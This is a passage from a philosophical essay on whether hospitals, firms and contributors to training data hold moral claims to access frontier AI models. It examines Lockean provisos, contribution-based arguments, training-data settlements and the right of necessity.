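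The hospital would like to compare itself to the traveller in the desert, but Nozick would probably compare it to the patients in another example. A medical researcher makes a drug from chemicals that anyone can buy, and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. People may die for lack of the drug, but he has not worsened their position by taking anything from them, because the chemicals are as plentiful as before and the drug would not exist without him.

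Nozick also imagines someone who finds a healing substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first this deprives nobody, since no one else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that somebody would have, and Nozick suggests limiting the finder's rights accordingly, perhaps by restricting his power to leave it to his heirs.

Nozick reasons the same way about patents. An inventor who patents a device takes nothing from people who would never have had it otherwise. But the patent does deprive a person who later invents the same device independently, and he thinks that person should be free to use it and sell it. Once everyone has heard of an invention, though, few people try to reinvent it, and it is hard to tell who did so independently. He therefore proposes that patents expire after roughly the time someone else would have taken to come up with the idea.

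By this standard a frontier developer would not keep an exclusive right for long, since published models are thought to be only months behind. But Anthropic has no patent-like right to stop a rival from training an equally good model, so a time limit would change little. The rule would matter if a government licensed two or three companies to build frontier models and forbade everyone else. The excluded companies would then be in the position of Nozick's independent inventor, and would have a complaint against the government even on his weak version of the proviso.

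Nozick's proviso also excludes losses caused by competition. If I buy materials, make the same thing as you and take your customers, I have made you worse off, but you have no complaint under the proviso.

### An equal share of nature

Libertarians disagree about what counts as "enough and as good," as Spafford (2023) notes in *When 'Enough and as Good' is Not Good Enough*. Justin Hughes reads the phrase as a kind of equal-opportunity rule under which each person can get as much as they are willing to work for. That rule works when good land is plentiful, but it is less help to someone born after the good land has been taken.

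Left-libertarians, such as Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne, agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but deny that whoever arrives first may keep what they find. Vallentyne's *Left-Libertarian Theories of Justice* describes them as holding that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way, so a person may take them only with the others' permission or in return for a significant payment. In Steiner's version, each person is entitled to an equal share of the value of the world's natural resources, and anyone who takes more owes the difference.

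This would give every patient of the German hospital, and everyone else in the world, an equal claim, but only to part of the value of the land, metals and fuel that go into a model. Vallentyne, in his piece for Liberty Fund, says that a person who owns all the inputs to a product owns the product. On that view, a developer that had paid what it owed for the natural resources and bought the other inputs fairly could do as it liked with the model.

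The payment owed under the proviso would probably be modest. Nozick suggested measuring the importance of original appropriation by the share of income that comes from land and raw materials rather than from human effort. For a frontier model that share is presumably small, since the raw materials in chips cost little compared with the chips themselves.

### Things people make

Nozick's example of the researcher suggests that anyone who makes something new can easily meet the proviso. Moore defends that conclusion at length with the example of a cook who invents a recipe for spicy noodles. The cook's effort gives him a weak claim that others should leave the recipe alone. This claim becomes a property right if his control of the recipe leaves nobody worse off than they were immediately before he invented it. Nobody else had the recipe then, so they lose nothing if they still don't have it.

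Moore's test is harder for an invention to pass than Nozick's because its baseline is much higher. Moore compares people with how they were a moment earlier, with everything they had acquired by then, rather than with a world in which nobody owns anything.

Waldron had objected to accounts of this kind with the case of a dying man who has resigned himself to death. The man then learns that a cure exists, and that its maker gives it to friends but refuses it to him because of his politics. He spends his last months in bitterness. Moore grants that the man is miserable but says this isn't the relevant kind of loss, since a man whose lover leaves him may be just as miserable without having been wronged. Moore also thinks it is a mistake to compare the patient's situation with the one he would be in if he had the drug, because by that standard I make you worse off by keeping my own car or heart.

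Moore also doesn't think it matters that people can copy an idea without using it up. Personal financial records and national security information can be copied in the same way, and few people think everyone should have those. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a developer must share its model's weights simply because copying them is free.

Gordon agrees that copying can wrong a creator and that the public has no natural right to cheap copies. But on her reading of Locke, the duty not to harm others comes before the creator's claim. Hard work cannot earn anyone a right to harm people or to cut them off from what was common to all. So she asks whether a new creation can itself leave people worse off.

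Her example, which Moore quotes, is an enzyme that greatly improves people's health. Someone adds it to the drinking water, and some of those who drink it can then no longer digest carbohydrates unless they keep taking it. There is as much food as ever, and as much of the raw material for the enzyme, but these people will starve unless someone can make the enzyme for them. If the inventor may forbid others to use the method, the people who now depend on the enzyme are worse off than if it had never been invented.

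Moore replies that whether withdrawing the enzyme wrongs its users depends on whether they agreed to take it. If somebody put it in their water without asking, taking it away would be a real harm. If a man knew the risk and chose to drink it, it isn't clear that the inventor wrongs him by withdrawing it, since he could have insisted on a lifetime's supply first.

People can come to depend on a model in both ways. A firm that dismisses its programmers and relies on Fable has made the same choice as Jimmy. A small clinic might never make such a choice, but find after some years that its insurers and suppliers expect replies at a speed that only users of frontier models can manage, and that the old paper forms no longer exist. The clinic is more like the people who drank the water, and its complaint gets stronger as the other ways of working disappear. The customers who lost Fable 5 in June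 2026 had used it for three days, so few of them can have depended on that particular model. Many more could have come to depend on it over three years.

Gordon's example most directly supports a freedom to imitate. The addicted people are worse off because the inventor can forbid others to use her method. The closest parallel is a developer's power to stop others from distilling its model. But the freedom to make the enzyme is useless to people who don't know how, and the clinic couldn't copy Fable even if it were allowed to. To help the clinic, the developer would have to reveal its secrets or keep supplying the service, and supplying the service would cost it much less.

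### A worked example

Whether a firm is worse off because it lacks access to a model depends on the baseline. In an invented case, a software firm would earn 100 a year if a certain model did not exist. Its rival trains the model, keeps it to itself and wins some of the firm's customers, so the firm earns 70. That is 30 less than if the model did not exist, and 60 less than the 130 the firm would earn if it could use the model too. But it is far more than the equivalent of 5 that the firm's owners would get in a world where nobody owned anything.

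| Baseline | What the firm would have there | Its loss at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns anything | 5 | None |
| The model does not exist | 100 | 30 |
| The model exists and everyone may use it | 130 | 60 |

Under Narveson's baseline (first row), the firm has no grounds for complaint, and neither does almost any other firm in a modern economy.

In the second row the firm is down by 30, and Moore's comparison with the moment before gives the same figure. If the firm had been growing and would have reached 110 by now without the model, it would have lost 40 compared with that, but still 30 compared with the moment before. Nozick would dismiss the complaint either way, because the loss comes from competition.

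Moore can't dismiss it so quickly, because he counts lost opportunities. He imagines two programmers, Fred and Ginger, who write nearly the same program at the same time. Fred then signs a distribution deal that lets him swamp the market. Moore concedes that on his own test Fred may have made Ginger worse off, and that the test may therefore be too strict. But he thinks her complaint is in a way illicit. She had those opportunities only because of the property system that let Fred beat her, they always carried the risk that someone would undercut her, and the system as a whole may compensate her. The software firm is in the same position, since it has presumably used many inventions that cost other people their customers.

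Even if the firm's loss of 30 does count, the firm has no claim to free access. The rival could pay it 30, or sell it access for any price up to 30, which would leave it with at least 100. Without the proviso the rival could charge nearly twice as much, since the firm would be better off buying access at 59 than staying at 70. So the proviso caps the price, as it does at the water hole.

In the third row, the firm compares its position with the one it would be in if it had the model, a comparison Moore rejects. G. A. Cohen gives a reason to take it more seriously. He objects that Nozick compares private ownership only with a world in which the thing stays unowned, although people might have owned it jointly, or somebody else might have acquired it first. A public laboratory might have trained the same model and opened it to everybody, so 100 is not the only reasonable baseline. But to claim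 the full 60, the firm would have to show that it was entitled to that outcome, and it can't show this just by pointing out that the outcome was possible.

A left-libertarian would give the firm's owners the same share of the payment for natural resources whether the firm made 70 or 130.

In a different case, the firm still falls from 100 to 70, but because criminals with a comparable model are breaking into its systems. A developer refuses to give the firm access to a less restricted model that could find the flaws first. Nozick's exception for competition no longer applies, since nobody is entitled to break in. The criminals owe the firm 30 but will not pay it.

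Whether the developer owes the firm anything depends on which alternative we compare with the present situation. If the developer's model had never existed but the criminals' model had, the firm would have 70, the same as it has now, so by that comparison refusing it access has not made it worse off. Moore similarly argues that Jones does not worsen Smith's situation by failing to take a punch meant for Smith. If neither model had existed, the firm would have 100, but it can hold the developer responsible for the difference only if the developer had something to do with the criminals' model.

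Sometimes a careless developer helped to cause the firm's loss, since the criminals may have stolen its weights, bypassed its filters, or distilled their model from its answers. Access to the less restricted version is then a better remedy than money, because the firm can use it to prevent the next break-in. The link is much weaker if the criminals downloaded a model that another company had published. Nozick's proviso does cover what an owner does in coordination with others, but developers who drive one another on by racing are hardly coordinating. Even if they were, this would show at most that each developer owes part of the loss.

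The firm might also reply that Nozick's desert case does apply, because its old defences no longer work and only the developer has a system that does. But Nozick adds in a footnote that the case would be different if the owner's water hole still held water only because he had taken special precautions. The developer did more than take precautions, since it built the system, so Nozick would probably side with the developer. The firm would do better to argue from its need than from the proviso.

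### Chips, power and land

Nozick's researcher does not violate the proviso because he uses chemicals that are easy to get. Some of a developer's materials are also still available to others, such as web pages, which remain in place after being copied, though their writers may be owed something. But nobody else can use a chip, a megawatt or a building site while a developer is using it.

Chips are the least troublesome of these, because people make them. High demand encourages manufacturers to build more factories, so over several years the researcher's defence covers chips too. Until then, a buyer could corner the supply. Nozick says that if a person may not appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, he may not buy it all either. Nozick thought this would almost never happen, because the price rises as the buyer gets closer to owning it all. The buyer could avoid the rising price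 only through something like simultaneous secret bids to all the sellers.

Suppose a few developers quietly signed contracts for the next three years' output of advanced chips. A university that had been outbid for some of them would have suffered an ordinary market loss. If it then found that there were none left at any price, its position would be much closer to that of someone in Nozick's desert, where one person has appropriated the only water hole. Under the strict proviso, it could also complain that it had lost the chance to train its own model, a loss that Nozick's version doesn't count. Its remedy would be some chips, on which it could run a published model such as Qwen, so a claim to chips can sometimes partly substitute for a claim to access.

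Electricity is harder, because new power lines can take years to build. In another invented case, a town's grid has 100 megawatts to spare. A data centre takes 90 of them, and a hospital that needs 15 for a new wing has to wait. Nozick allows that crowding and inconvenience can make people worse off when less remains for general use, even though something is left. The grid is also more like Locke's village common than his river, because its customers paid for it through their bills and the law decides who may connect to it. The data centre therefore can't claim the spare capacity merely because it asked first.

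Land is the clearest case. Nobody made it, and it lasts forever, has a fixed location and always has neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this that any owner's use of land affects other people, both nearby and in the future. A data centre on a river bank may leave plenty of land elsewhere in the country, but none as good for the people who live beside that river. Steiner's equal shares are also easiest to apply to land, since the value of a bare site does not come from its owner's work.

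The proviso therefore applies more strongly to what a developer buys than to the weights it produces. Even so, it supports a claim to use the model only indirectly. The town could accept free use of the developer's models as compensation for the 90 megawatts, but the developer could instead pay for a new power line.

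## Claims based on contribution

A town that lost its spare electricity to a data centre can complain about what the developer took. Other people's complaint is that they helped to make the model. Suppose a nurse at the German hospital has spent ten years correcting medical articles on Wikipedia, and Anthropic trained Mythos partly on those articles. The articles are still there, so she has lost nothing and the Lockean proviso gives her no claim. But people who help to make something valuable usually expect something in return, and Anthropic has given her nothing.

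### What other people put in

Williams (2026), an astronomer, writes in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that developers train the major models on close to the entire internet. Williams calls the scientific literature an information commons, which nobody owns and everybody shares, and says much the same of Wikipedia and of free software such as Linux. OpenAI has said in a legal filing that it could not train today's leading models without copyrighted material.

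Williams also thinks that the training text accounts for most of a model's value, and that the companies' own work is incidental by comparison. The evidence is a 2025 paper by Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel, who estimated what developers would have to spend if they paid people to produce the text, and found that this would be the largest cost of making a model. But the cost of replacing a thing doesn't measure how much it adds. A fishing village might need a billion pounds to rebuild its natural harbour, but that wouldn't mean the harbour deserves most of the credit for the catch. Williams adds that AI companies all reuse the same public collections of web pages, but this also counts against the argument, because anyone could download those pages and only a handful of companies have produced a frontier model.

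The text was certainly necessary, though, and so were the publicly funded research, the schools that taught the engineers and the power grid.

### Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh 2026) contains the fullest recent argument that such contributions matter. Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer. The paper's Central Claim is that advanced technologies belong to the whole world, meaning that everyone is entitled to gain materially from them, including people who had no direct part in making them. This entitlement is met only if people actually benefit, not merely if nobody prevents them from benefiting. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh define advanced technologies as those that profoundly change many aspects of life and can be expected to create enormous value, and they think advanced AI is likely to qualify.

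Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments:

- Human rights: when a technology is necessary for meeting basic needs, or is the best feasible way to meet them, people whose needs go unmet have a claim to it.
- Global benefit: people who can do enormous good at a comparatively small cost to themselves ought to do it.
- Circumstances of birth: it is unfair that people's prospects depend so heavily on where they were born, and spreading technology can make those prospects more equal.
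- The tree of knowledge: every new technology grows out of knowledge and work that other people supplied, so its makers owe a return.
- Global economic institutions: the rules of the world economy are coercive and unjust, and those who profit from them share a duty to use their technology to put this right.

Only the tree of knowledge argument depends on who contributed. It is really two arguments. The practice argument concerns science as something people carry on across generations:

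1. Science is a joint enterprise for everyone's benefit, and no person, company or country could have built up its stock of knowledge alone.
2. People who draw on that stock should add to it in turn, a norm the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism.
3. AI developers draw on it deliberately, on an industrial scale, and make money from it.
4. Publishing what they learn would be one way to add to it, but this can be dangerous, and may not be enough even when it is safe.
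5. So developers should see to it that people benefit materially, for example by investing in the education and health of those who will carry the enterprise on.

The contributors argument concerns people alive now:

1. A modern AI system depends on the work of a vast number of people, including miners, teachers, taxpayers and those who keep transport running.
2. Everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back, and those who contribute more should get more.
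3. Salaries, taxes and prices have not fairly repaid all of them.
4. Nobody can trace each person's contribution in detail.
5. So the best practical way to repay the contributors is to make sure that everyone benefits.

### Benefits nobody asked for

The practice argument resembles the principle of fairness that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the political philosopher John Rawls proposed. Under this principle, when people limit their own freedom to make a fair cooperative venture work, those who benefit from it owe them the same restraint.

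Nozick rejected this with an example. Your 364 neighbours find a public address system and draw up a rota that gives each adult one day a year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You sometimes open your window and enjoy it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to take it, because you might prefer having no broadcasts to giving up a day for them. He also thinks nobody may throw a book into your house and then demand payment. He concludes that we don't owe society a "general floating debt" just because we all benefit from a language and institutions that long-forgotten people created.

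Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that Nozick was only denying that others may use force to collect a debt for benefits received, but this understates his objection. He discusses enforcement first, then uses the example of neighborhood broadcasts to argue that listeners have no obligation to take a day running them.

Their better reply is that developers don't benefit passively. *Political Obligation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains philosopher A. John Simmons's similar distinction between benefits people can hardly avoid, such as national defence, and those they have to take up, for example by calling an ambulance. Someone who takes up a benefit may owe something in return even if someone who merely receives one doesn't. A developer that downloads the web to build a product is more like a neighbour who records all 138 broadcasts and sells the recordings than like the neighbour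 at the window. Most people would think the neighbour selling recordings owed the performers something.

But active use can't be the whole explanation. An engineer who gets rich by applying calculus uses it deliberately, yet owes nothing to Newton's heirs. If the performers had put up a sign inviting people to record them, the neighbour would owe them thanks at most. It also matters whether the contributors gave anything up. Scientists accept limits for the sake of a common enterprise by publishing results they could have kept to themselves. Someone who posts a restaurant review accepts no such limits, so the principle of fairness fits the scientist's claim much better.

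### Debts to the dead

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh trace modern AI back to Leibniz and Boole, who worked out binary arithmetic and logic. Nobody can repay them, but one response is to benefit later generations instead. Gosseries calls this descending reciprocity in *Theories of intergenerational justice* (2008). On this view, each generation owes something to the next because it received something from the previous one, and it must pass on at least as much as it inherited. In *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity* (2009), Gosseries considers the objection that receiving something need not oblige anybody to give something back.

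Even if it does, the duty does little to support the nurse's claim to access, because a whole generation owes it to the next one. A developer does its part if it leaves the stock of knowledge no smaller than it found it, and AI has already added many new results to mathematics.

A stronger charge against developers is that they are damaging the commons. Williams reports that Wikipedia had to prohibit nearly all contributions written with the help of language models because so many were unacceptable, and that volunteers who maintain free software receive many worthless submissions. If this makes the commons harder to keep up, the next generation will inherit less, and the companies that profited from it should help to repair it. They could, for example, pay for better tools for Wikipedia's editors, which would help the nurse as an editor but wouldn't give her access to Mythos.

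### Who contributed, and how much

The contributors argument is more promising for someone who is alive and did some of the work. But the Central Claim covers everyone, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask whether fishers, farmers, small children and the inhabitants of remote islands have all contributed to AI. One of their answers is that humanity owns the earth's resources in common, but this is Steiner's and Vallentyne's argument about natural resources, not an argument about contribution. Their other answer is that contributions are so widespread and hard to trace that it is best to make sure everyone benefits. For children, they suggest falling back on the practice argument.

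The contributors argument gives a good reason for paying everyone, but it doesn't show that everyone is owed payment. Suppose the people of a village fill sandbags all night to stop a flood, and nobody records who helped. If the government then sends a reward, it is sensible to divide it equally, so even a baby gets a share. The baby did nothing to earn that share and gets it because there is no record of who helped.

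If contributions become easier to trace, there is less reason to share equally. *Dream machine* (2026) describes a start-up, Musical AI, that offers to calculate how much each input contributed to what a model produces, so that the input's maker can charge for a licence accordingly. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that large contributions may deserve larger returns. They quote the philosopher John Broome, who holds that stronger claims require more satisfaction than weaker ones but that weaker claims still require some. This principle also supports developers' claims, since their contribution is very large.

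It is hard to say how large a claim based on contribution is, because the contributions depend on one another. In a hypothetical example, a model earns $1 billion more than it cost. It would have earned nothing without either the training text or the developer, so each side can truthfully say that the whole $1 billion depended on it, but they can't both have all of it. If they split it evenly and 500 million people wrote the text, the writers get $1 each on average. At the list price of Mythos 5.2, a dollar buys 25,000 tokens. Someone who contributed a thousand times as much as the average writer would get $1,000, which is worth having but would not pay for a hospital's use of a frontier model for long.

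### Whether contributors have already been paid

Many contributors have received something in return. Engineers earn salaries, chip makers have been paid for their chips, and the state collects tax from all of them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that this is enough for everyone, citing rare earth miners in distant countries.

The miner may well be underpaid, but he would be just as underpaid if the minerals went into washing machines. His complaint is against his employer, or against the trade rules that keep his wages low, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument about global economic institutions addresses it better. Teachers and taxpayers can make a similar claim, but they also contribute to every other industry, so their claim is mainly a reason to tax AI developers properly.

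By contrast, the developer never paid most of the people who wrote the text. It could reply that they can now use a model built from their work. Williams considers the comparison with fertiliser companies, whose products greatly raise farmers' harvests, but advises caution because those who sell AI seek fortunes while most scholars don't work for profit. Another problem is that anybody else can buy the model on the same terms. If the nurse and a man who has never written a word online both pay $20 a month, the price doesn't reward her for having helped.

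### Payment for training data

Book authors have got furthest with a claim of this kind, though they received money rather than access. Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for training Claude on pirated copies of their books. Anthropic settled in 2025 for $1.5 billion, and a judge in San Francisco gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement* (2026).

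The authors won this money because Anthropic had kept more than 7 million pirated books in a central library, not because their books had contributed to Claude. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) explains that an earlier judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training on the books was fair use, which American copyright law permits without payment. On that reasoning, an author whose book Anthropic had bought and trained on would have had no case, although her book had contributed just as much. The settlement is better evidence of how to satisfy contributors than of what they are legally owed for contributing. Some authors objected that $1.5 billion was too little, and others opted out and are still suing.

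The picture agency Shutterstock licenses its collection as training data and pays photographers through a contributor fund. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) concludes that such payments may lead AI to displace more of the creators. Most writers have no such scheme. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), which surveys laws, court decisions and official guidance, finds no general binding remedy for training that took place before the new rules. It also notes that the rules deal almost entirely with money, although authors in many countries also have a right to be credited and to object to distortions of their work. A contributor may therefore want credit, or may want to be left out of the training data altogether. An account on Mythos would provide neither, and free use of AI would hardly compensate a novelist who detests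 it.

### Access or only a return

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not claim that contribution earns access. They call the Central Claim largely "mechanism agnostic," meaning that everyone must benefit but how they benefit is left open. A developer could give the technology away, subsidise it, or sell it widely at a price that doesn't keep too many people out. Governments could provide it as a public service, or a fund like the proposed Windfall Trust could pass part of AI's profits to everyone alive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only a moral claim to keep the benefits exclusively. They also accept that a dangerous technology may justify limits on sharing knowledge, if people benefit in some other way. So if Anthropic uses Mythos to repair the software that the German hospital runs on, and pays its share of tax, the Central Claim gives the hospital no obvious ground for demanding an account.

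Yet their opening example seems to favour access. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented the obstetric forceps. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, hiding it under surgical drapes as they worked. After a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723, forceps became standard practice within about a decade. Women in labour needed a safe delivery, not the design, but the Chamberlens could attend only so many births, so they could spread the benefit widely only by sharing the instrument.

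Frontier developers are also short of capacity, but they can relieve the shortage in other ways, by letting other companies with data centres run their models under the same safeguards or by building more data centres of their own. If they refused to do either, the comparison with the forceps would be much closer.

Some contributions do earn access. When villagers dig a well together, each of them may draw water from it, because they dug it to have water. A farmer who supplies a baker with flour should be paid for it, but has no right to use the oven. The nurse is more like the farmer, since she didn't correct articles in order to have Mythos. If a hundred hospitals had pooled their records and staff to train a model, and one of them were then shut out, it would have the same complaint as a villager barred from the well. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) considers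 a case in between, in which developers pool recordings of tens of thousands of people's brain activity. It distinguishes who may build on the pooled data from who shares in the benefits, and the people who supplied the recordings may care much more about the benefits.

Contributors can also set terms in advance. A programmer who releases software under the GNU General Public License lets anyone use and change it, provided that derivative works carry the same licence. Wikipedia's licence has a similar condition. People who chose such terms asked for openness in return, so they come closest to having earned access, and possibly even the weights, by contributing. But the GPL's condition takes effect when someone distributes software, and a developer that keeps its weights private does not distribute the model. People also dispute whether a model counts as derived from everything it learned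 from. The nurse can fairly say that Anthropic has ignored the spirit of Wikipedia's terms, and that moral complaint has some weight even if she would lose in court.

Someone whose writing was used to train Anthropic's models contributed to their weights. She supplied none of the chips that Anthropic uses to answer questions, and every answer takes up some of their capacity. Her contribution could therefore earn her, at most, a lower price that covers the cost of running the model but includes no charge for the text.

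The philosophers Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown think that people who owe a return for a benefit may choose how to make it. In an example both of them use, John runs on paths that his neighbours clean every Saturday. He won't help, but he bakes them cakes every week, which seems fair. If Zhu and Brown are right, a developer that owes the public something may choose to pay taxes or endow a fund instead of opening its model.

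Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, argues that accounts that let people choose how to repay others' contributions allow too much choice. In one example, Dolores's neighbours take turns driving the children to school, and Dolores, who dislikes driving, writes a poem in their honour instead. She may believe that this is an equal contribution, because people tend to overrate their own efforts. Klosko is mainly concerned with the duty to obey the law, and he argues that large numbers of people will never agree on what is fair and should settle it democratically. A developer that offers the public a chatbot with a daily limit and considers this generous may, like Dolores, be overrating its contribution.

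But Klosko also finds it unfair for those who provided a benefit to dictate the return. If Clara's neighbours trim the trees on her street, they may not order her to paint the firehouse red. Contributors therefore can't impose their preferred return any more than developers can, and the nurse can't insist on an account just because she would rather have that than money. A parliament could decide that developers must give the public access in return, perhaps because schools and hospitals would gain more from using the models than from the cash. The duty to give access would then come from the parliament's decision, and contribution would explain only why the developers owed anything.

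### An intergenerational civil right

In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should recognise access to AI as a right. They argue that developers build AI from knowledge the public produced, and that restricting its outputs hands the benefits of that knowledge to private owners. Patents and copyrights expire because knowledge ultimately belongs to the public, they say, and public libraries make it available to rich and poor alike. They add that AI is becoming necessary for equal opportunity in education and employment. They call the right intergenerational because AI uses so much energy that unlimited access now could harm people in the future.

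The contribution argument supports their premise about where the knowledge came from and their statement that "the benefits of AI should be broadly and equitably distributed," but they don't explain why people should have a right of access rather than just a share of the benefits. The analogy with libraries doesn't explain this either, because a library card gives people access to books, and the nurse can still read every article she corrected. Patents and copyrights expire only after many years, which suggests that developers should eventually open their old models, but the people left out of Glasswing wanted the newest one.

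Their proposal for rationing is more useful, because claims to use a model compete for limited computing power. They mention max-min fairness, a rule that fills the smallest requests first and divides what remains among the larger ones. If a model can do 100 units of work and a hospital wants 10, a start-up 40 and a bank 80, they get 10, 40 and 50. The rule ignores what each contributed, and it would be strange to give the bank a larger share because its staff had written more of the text on the internet.

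Their remaining point, about opportunity, does not depend on contribution. A jobseeker whose rivals all have a frontier model may be shut out of work because she can't afford one. If that is unjust, it is equally unjust whether she has edited a thousand articles or never written anything a model could be trained on.

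## Claims based on need and on protection from domination

The German hospital could need Mythos even if it contributed nothing to the model's training, for example if criminals locked its patient records and it had to turn away people having strokes. Theologians and lawyers have argued for centuries that need this severe limits what owners may keep to themselves.

### The right of necessity

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas asked in his *Summa Theologiae* whether it is lawful to steal through stress of need. He thought that human laws divide goods among owners but can't override God's purpose in providing them, which is to meet human needs. He concluded that whatever people have in excess is owed to the poor. Since the same goods can't help everyone in need, each owner ordinarily manages his own and uses them to help others. But when a starving man's need is obvious and urgent,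 and nothing else will meet it, he may take another's bread, openly or in secret. Aquinas thought this was not theft, because the man's need makes the bread his.

*Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas* (Bierson and Sigourney 2023) defends the view that a starving man who takes the food he needs is not stealing. This can sound like a trick for believing both that theft is always wrong and that the starving man may eat, but Bierson and Sigourney argue that no other view fits our ordinary intuitions about keeping and taking. They conclude that in one basic sense things belong to those who need them.

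The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius reached a similar result in 1625, in *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of his treatise on war and peace. He supposed that people once held the earth in common and later agreed to divide it. He inferred that they kept an exception for extreme necessity, because they would have wanted to depart as little as possible from natural fairness. On his view, people on a voyage must pool their private food when supplies run short, and people may pull down a neighbour's house to stop a spreading fire.

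*Grotius Property Right and Necessity Right* reads Grotius as placing all private property below a general right to use natural resources to stay alive. Marey (2019), in *A Kantian Critique of Grotius*, doubts that Grotius's idea of original common possession is a fruitful basis for the rights of people in extreme need today. The doubt is stronger for AI, since humanity never held a model in common. But Grotius's conclusion can be defended without assuming original common possession, because people who agree to respect one another's property have good reason to insist on an exception for emergencies, whatever the property is.

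Locke put the point in terms of charity in the first of his *Two Treatises of Government*. He was arguing against Sir Robert Filmer, who thought that Adam had owned the whole earth and that kings inherited their right to rule from him. Locke answered that owning everything would not have entitled Adam to starve anyone. He wrote that God has given a needy man "a right to the surplusage" of his brother's goods, and that charity entitles him to enough of another's plenty to keep him from extreme want if he has no other means of living.

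*The Charitable John Locke* (2009) interprets this as a duty of the prosperous to give, not as a right of the poor to help themselves. It also points out that Locke doesn't mention charity in his main chapter on property, and argues that this is because he kept justice and charity on separate levels.

The difference between being permitted to take something and being owed it matters more for an AI model than for bread. A starving man who takes a loaf needs nothing more from the baker, but a hospital that took a model's weights would have no data centre to run them in. A permission to take them would therefore do little for the hospital, which needs Anthropic or somebody else to have a duty to supply the service.

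### Three conditions

Aquinas, Grotius and Locke all attach conditions to the claim, and Grotius spells them out most fully.

- The need is grave. Aquinas has in mind a person in imminent danger, and Locke a person in extreme want.
- No other means will serve. Grotius tells people in distress to go to a magistrate, and to plead with the owner, before they take anything. He cites Plato, who let people draw from a neighbour's well only after they had dug for water on their own land. The Athenian lawgiver Solon set the depth at forty cubits, about eighteen metres, to relieve hardship without encouraging laziness.
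- The owner can spare the thing. For Aquinas and Locke the claim is to surplus, and Grotius lets an owner who is in equal need keep what he has.

Grotius adds that the person who takes must repay the owner if he ever can. The hospital could easily do this, since it offered to pay from the start.

He also thinks the permission ends when the emergency does. In war, for instance, a state may occupy neutral land if it has real grounds to believe that the enemy is about to seize it, but it must respect the owner's other rights and return the land afterwards. A developer can close a hospital's account once the danger has passed, but it can't take back copies of the weights. So the right of necessity can support temporary use of a model, but hardly possession of one.

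Grotius also recognised a right to use someone else's property, even without an emergency, if the use does the owner no harm, as when one man lights his fire from another's flame. Copying a frontier model's weights would leave the developer with its own copy, but the developer would lose its secret and many of its customers. The argument fits retired models better. Grotius mentions Plutarch's remark that travellers who have finished a voyage should leave the sea-marks standing for those who come after. A developer that no longer sells an old model, and would lose nothing by publishing it, needs some reason to withhold it, such as the danger of misuse.

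### Religious and legal successors

The Catholic Church's Second Vatican Council, held in the 1960s, repeated that people in extreme necessity may take what they need from the riches of others. America Magazine cited the passage when it asked whether "looting" was the right word for everything happening in the streets of Port-au-Prince.

The universal destination of goods is the principle that private property is legitimate but not absolute, because the goods of the earth are meant for everyone. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV extended it to digital technology in *Magnifica Humanitas*, which includes patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data among such goods. He fears that if a few people hold them "without adequate forms of sharing and access", the gap will widen between those who can take part in the digital revolution and those who can't. Gardels, in *Pope Leo*, reports that Leo presented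 the document alongside Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and emphasises Leo's view that growth should include the poor from the outset, without waiting for governments to redistribute the proceeds.

This principle covers much more than emergencies, but it is less definite. "Sharing and access" could mean cheap subscriptions, published weights or a tax. Consumer Choice Center's *Pope Leo, open source tech champion?*, a commentary by an advocacy group, argues that the market already provides what the Pope wants. Anyone with a phone can use ChatGPT or Gemini for free, and anyone with a suitable computer can download a model such as Google's Gemma or the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi. That is a good answer about ordinary chatbots for people with an internet connection, but it doesn't apply to Mythos, which nobody can get just by subscribing.

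Human rights law contains a similar, secular idea. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits" (quoted in Porsdam and Porsdam Mann, *The Right to Science*) and protects authors' interests in what they produce. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) made this a treaty obligation. *Codifying the human right to science* (Schabas 2023) reproduces a December 1945 draft that went further. The draft promised inventors a fair return but directed states not to let patents and copyrights create monopolies that keep people from the benefits of science.

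The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the Covenant, interpreted Article 15 in *General comment No. 25* (2020). Under this interpretation, the right covers taking part in science as well as receiving its products. States should ensure equal access to the applications of science, particularly those people need to enjoy other rights, and they have a core duty to ensure access to applications critical to health. States may restrict access, but only by law, for the general welfare, and by the least restrictive means that will work.

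The export control order of June 2026 would have been hard to justify under this test. Anthropic complained that it followed no transparent statutory process, and a ban on all foreign nationals seems to conflict with the committee's rule against discrimination by national origin. But the United States has signed the Covenant without ratifying it, and Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the committee's interpretation is not binding. The Covenant's duties also fall on states. The committee wants states to make large technology companies assess their effects on human rights, but it doesn't give a patient a direct claim on a company. Under the Covenant, the German hospital's complaint is against Germany, which could buy access, bargain for it or pay for other protection.

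### A human right to benefit from AI

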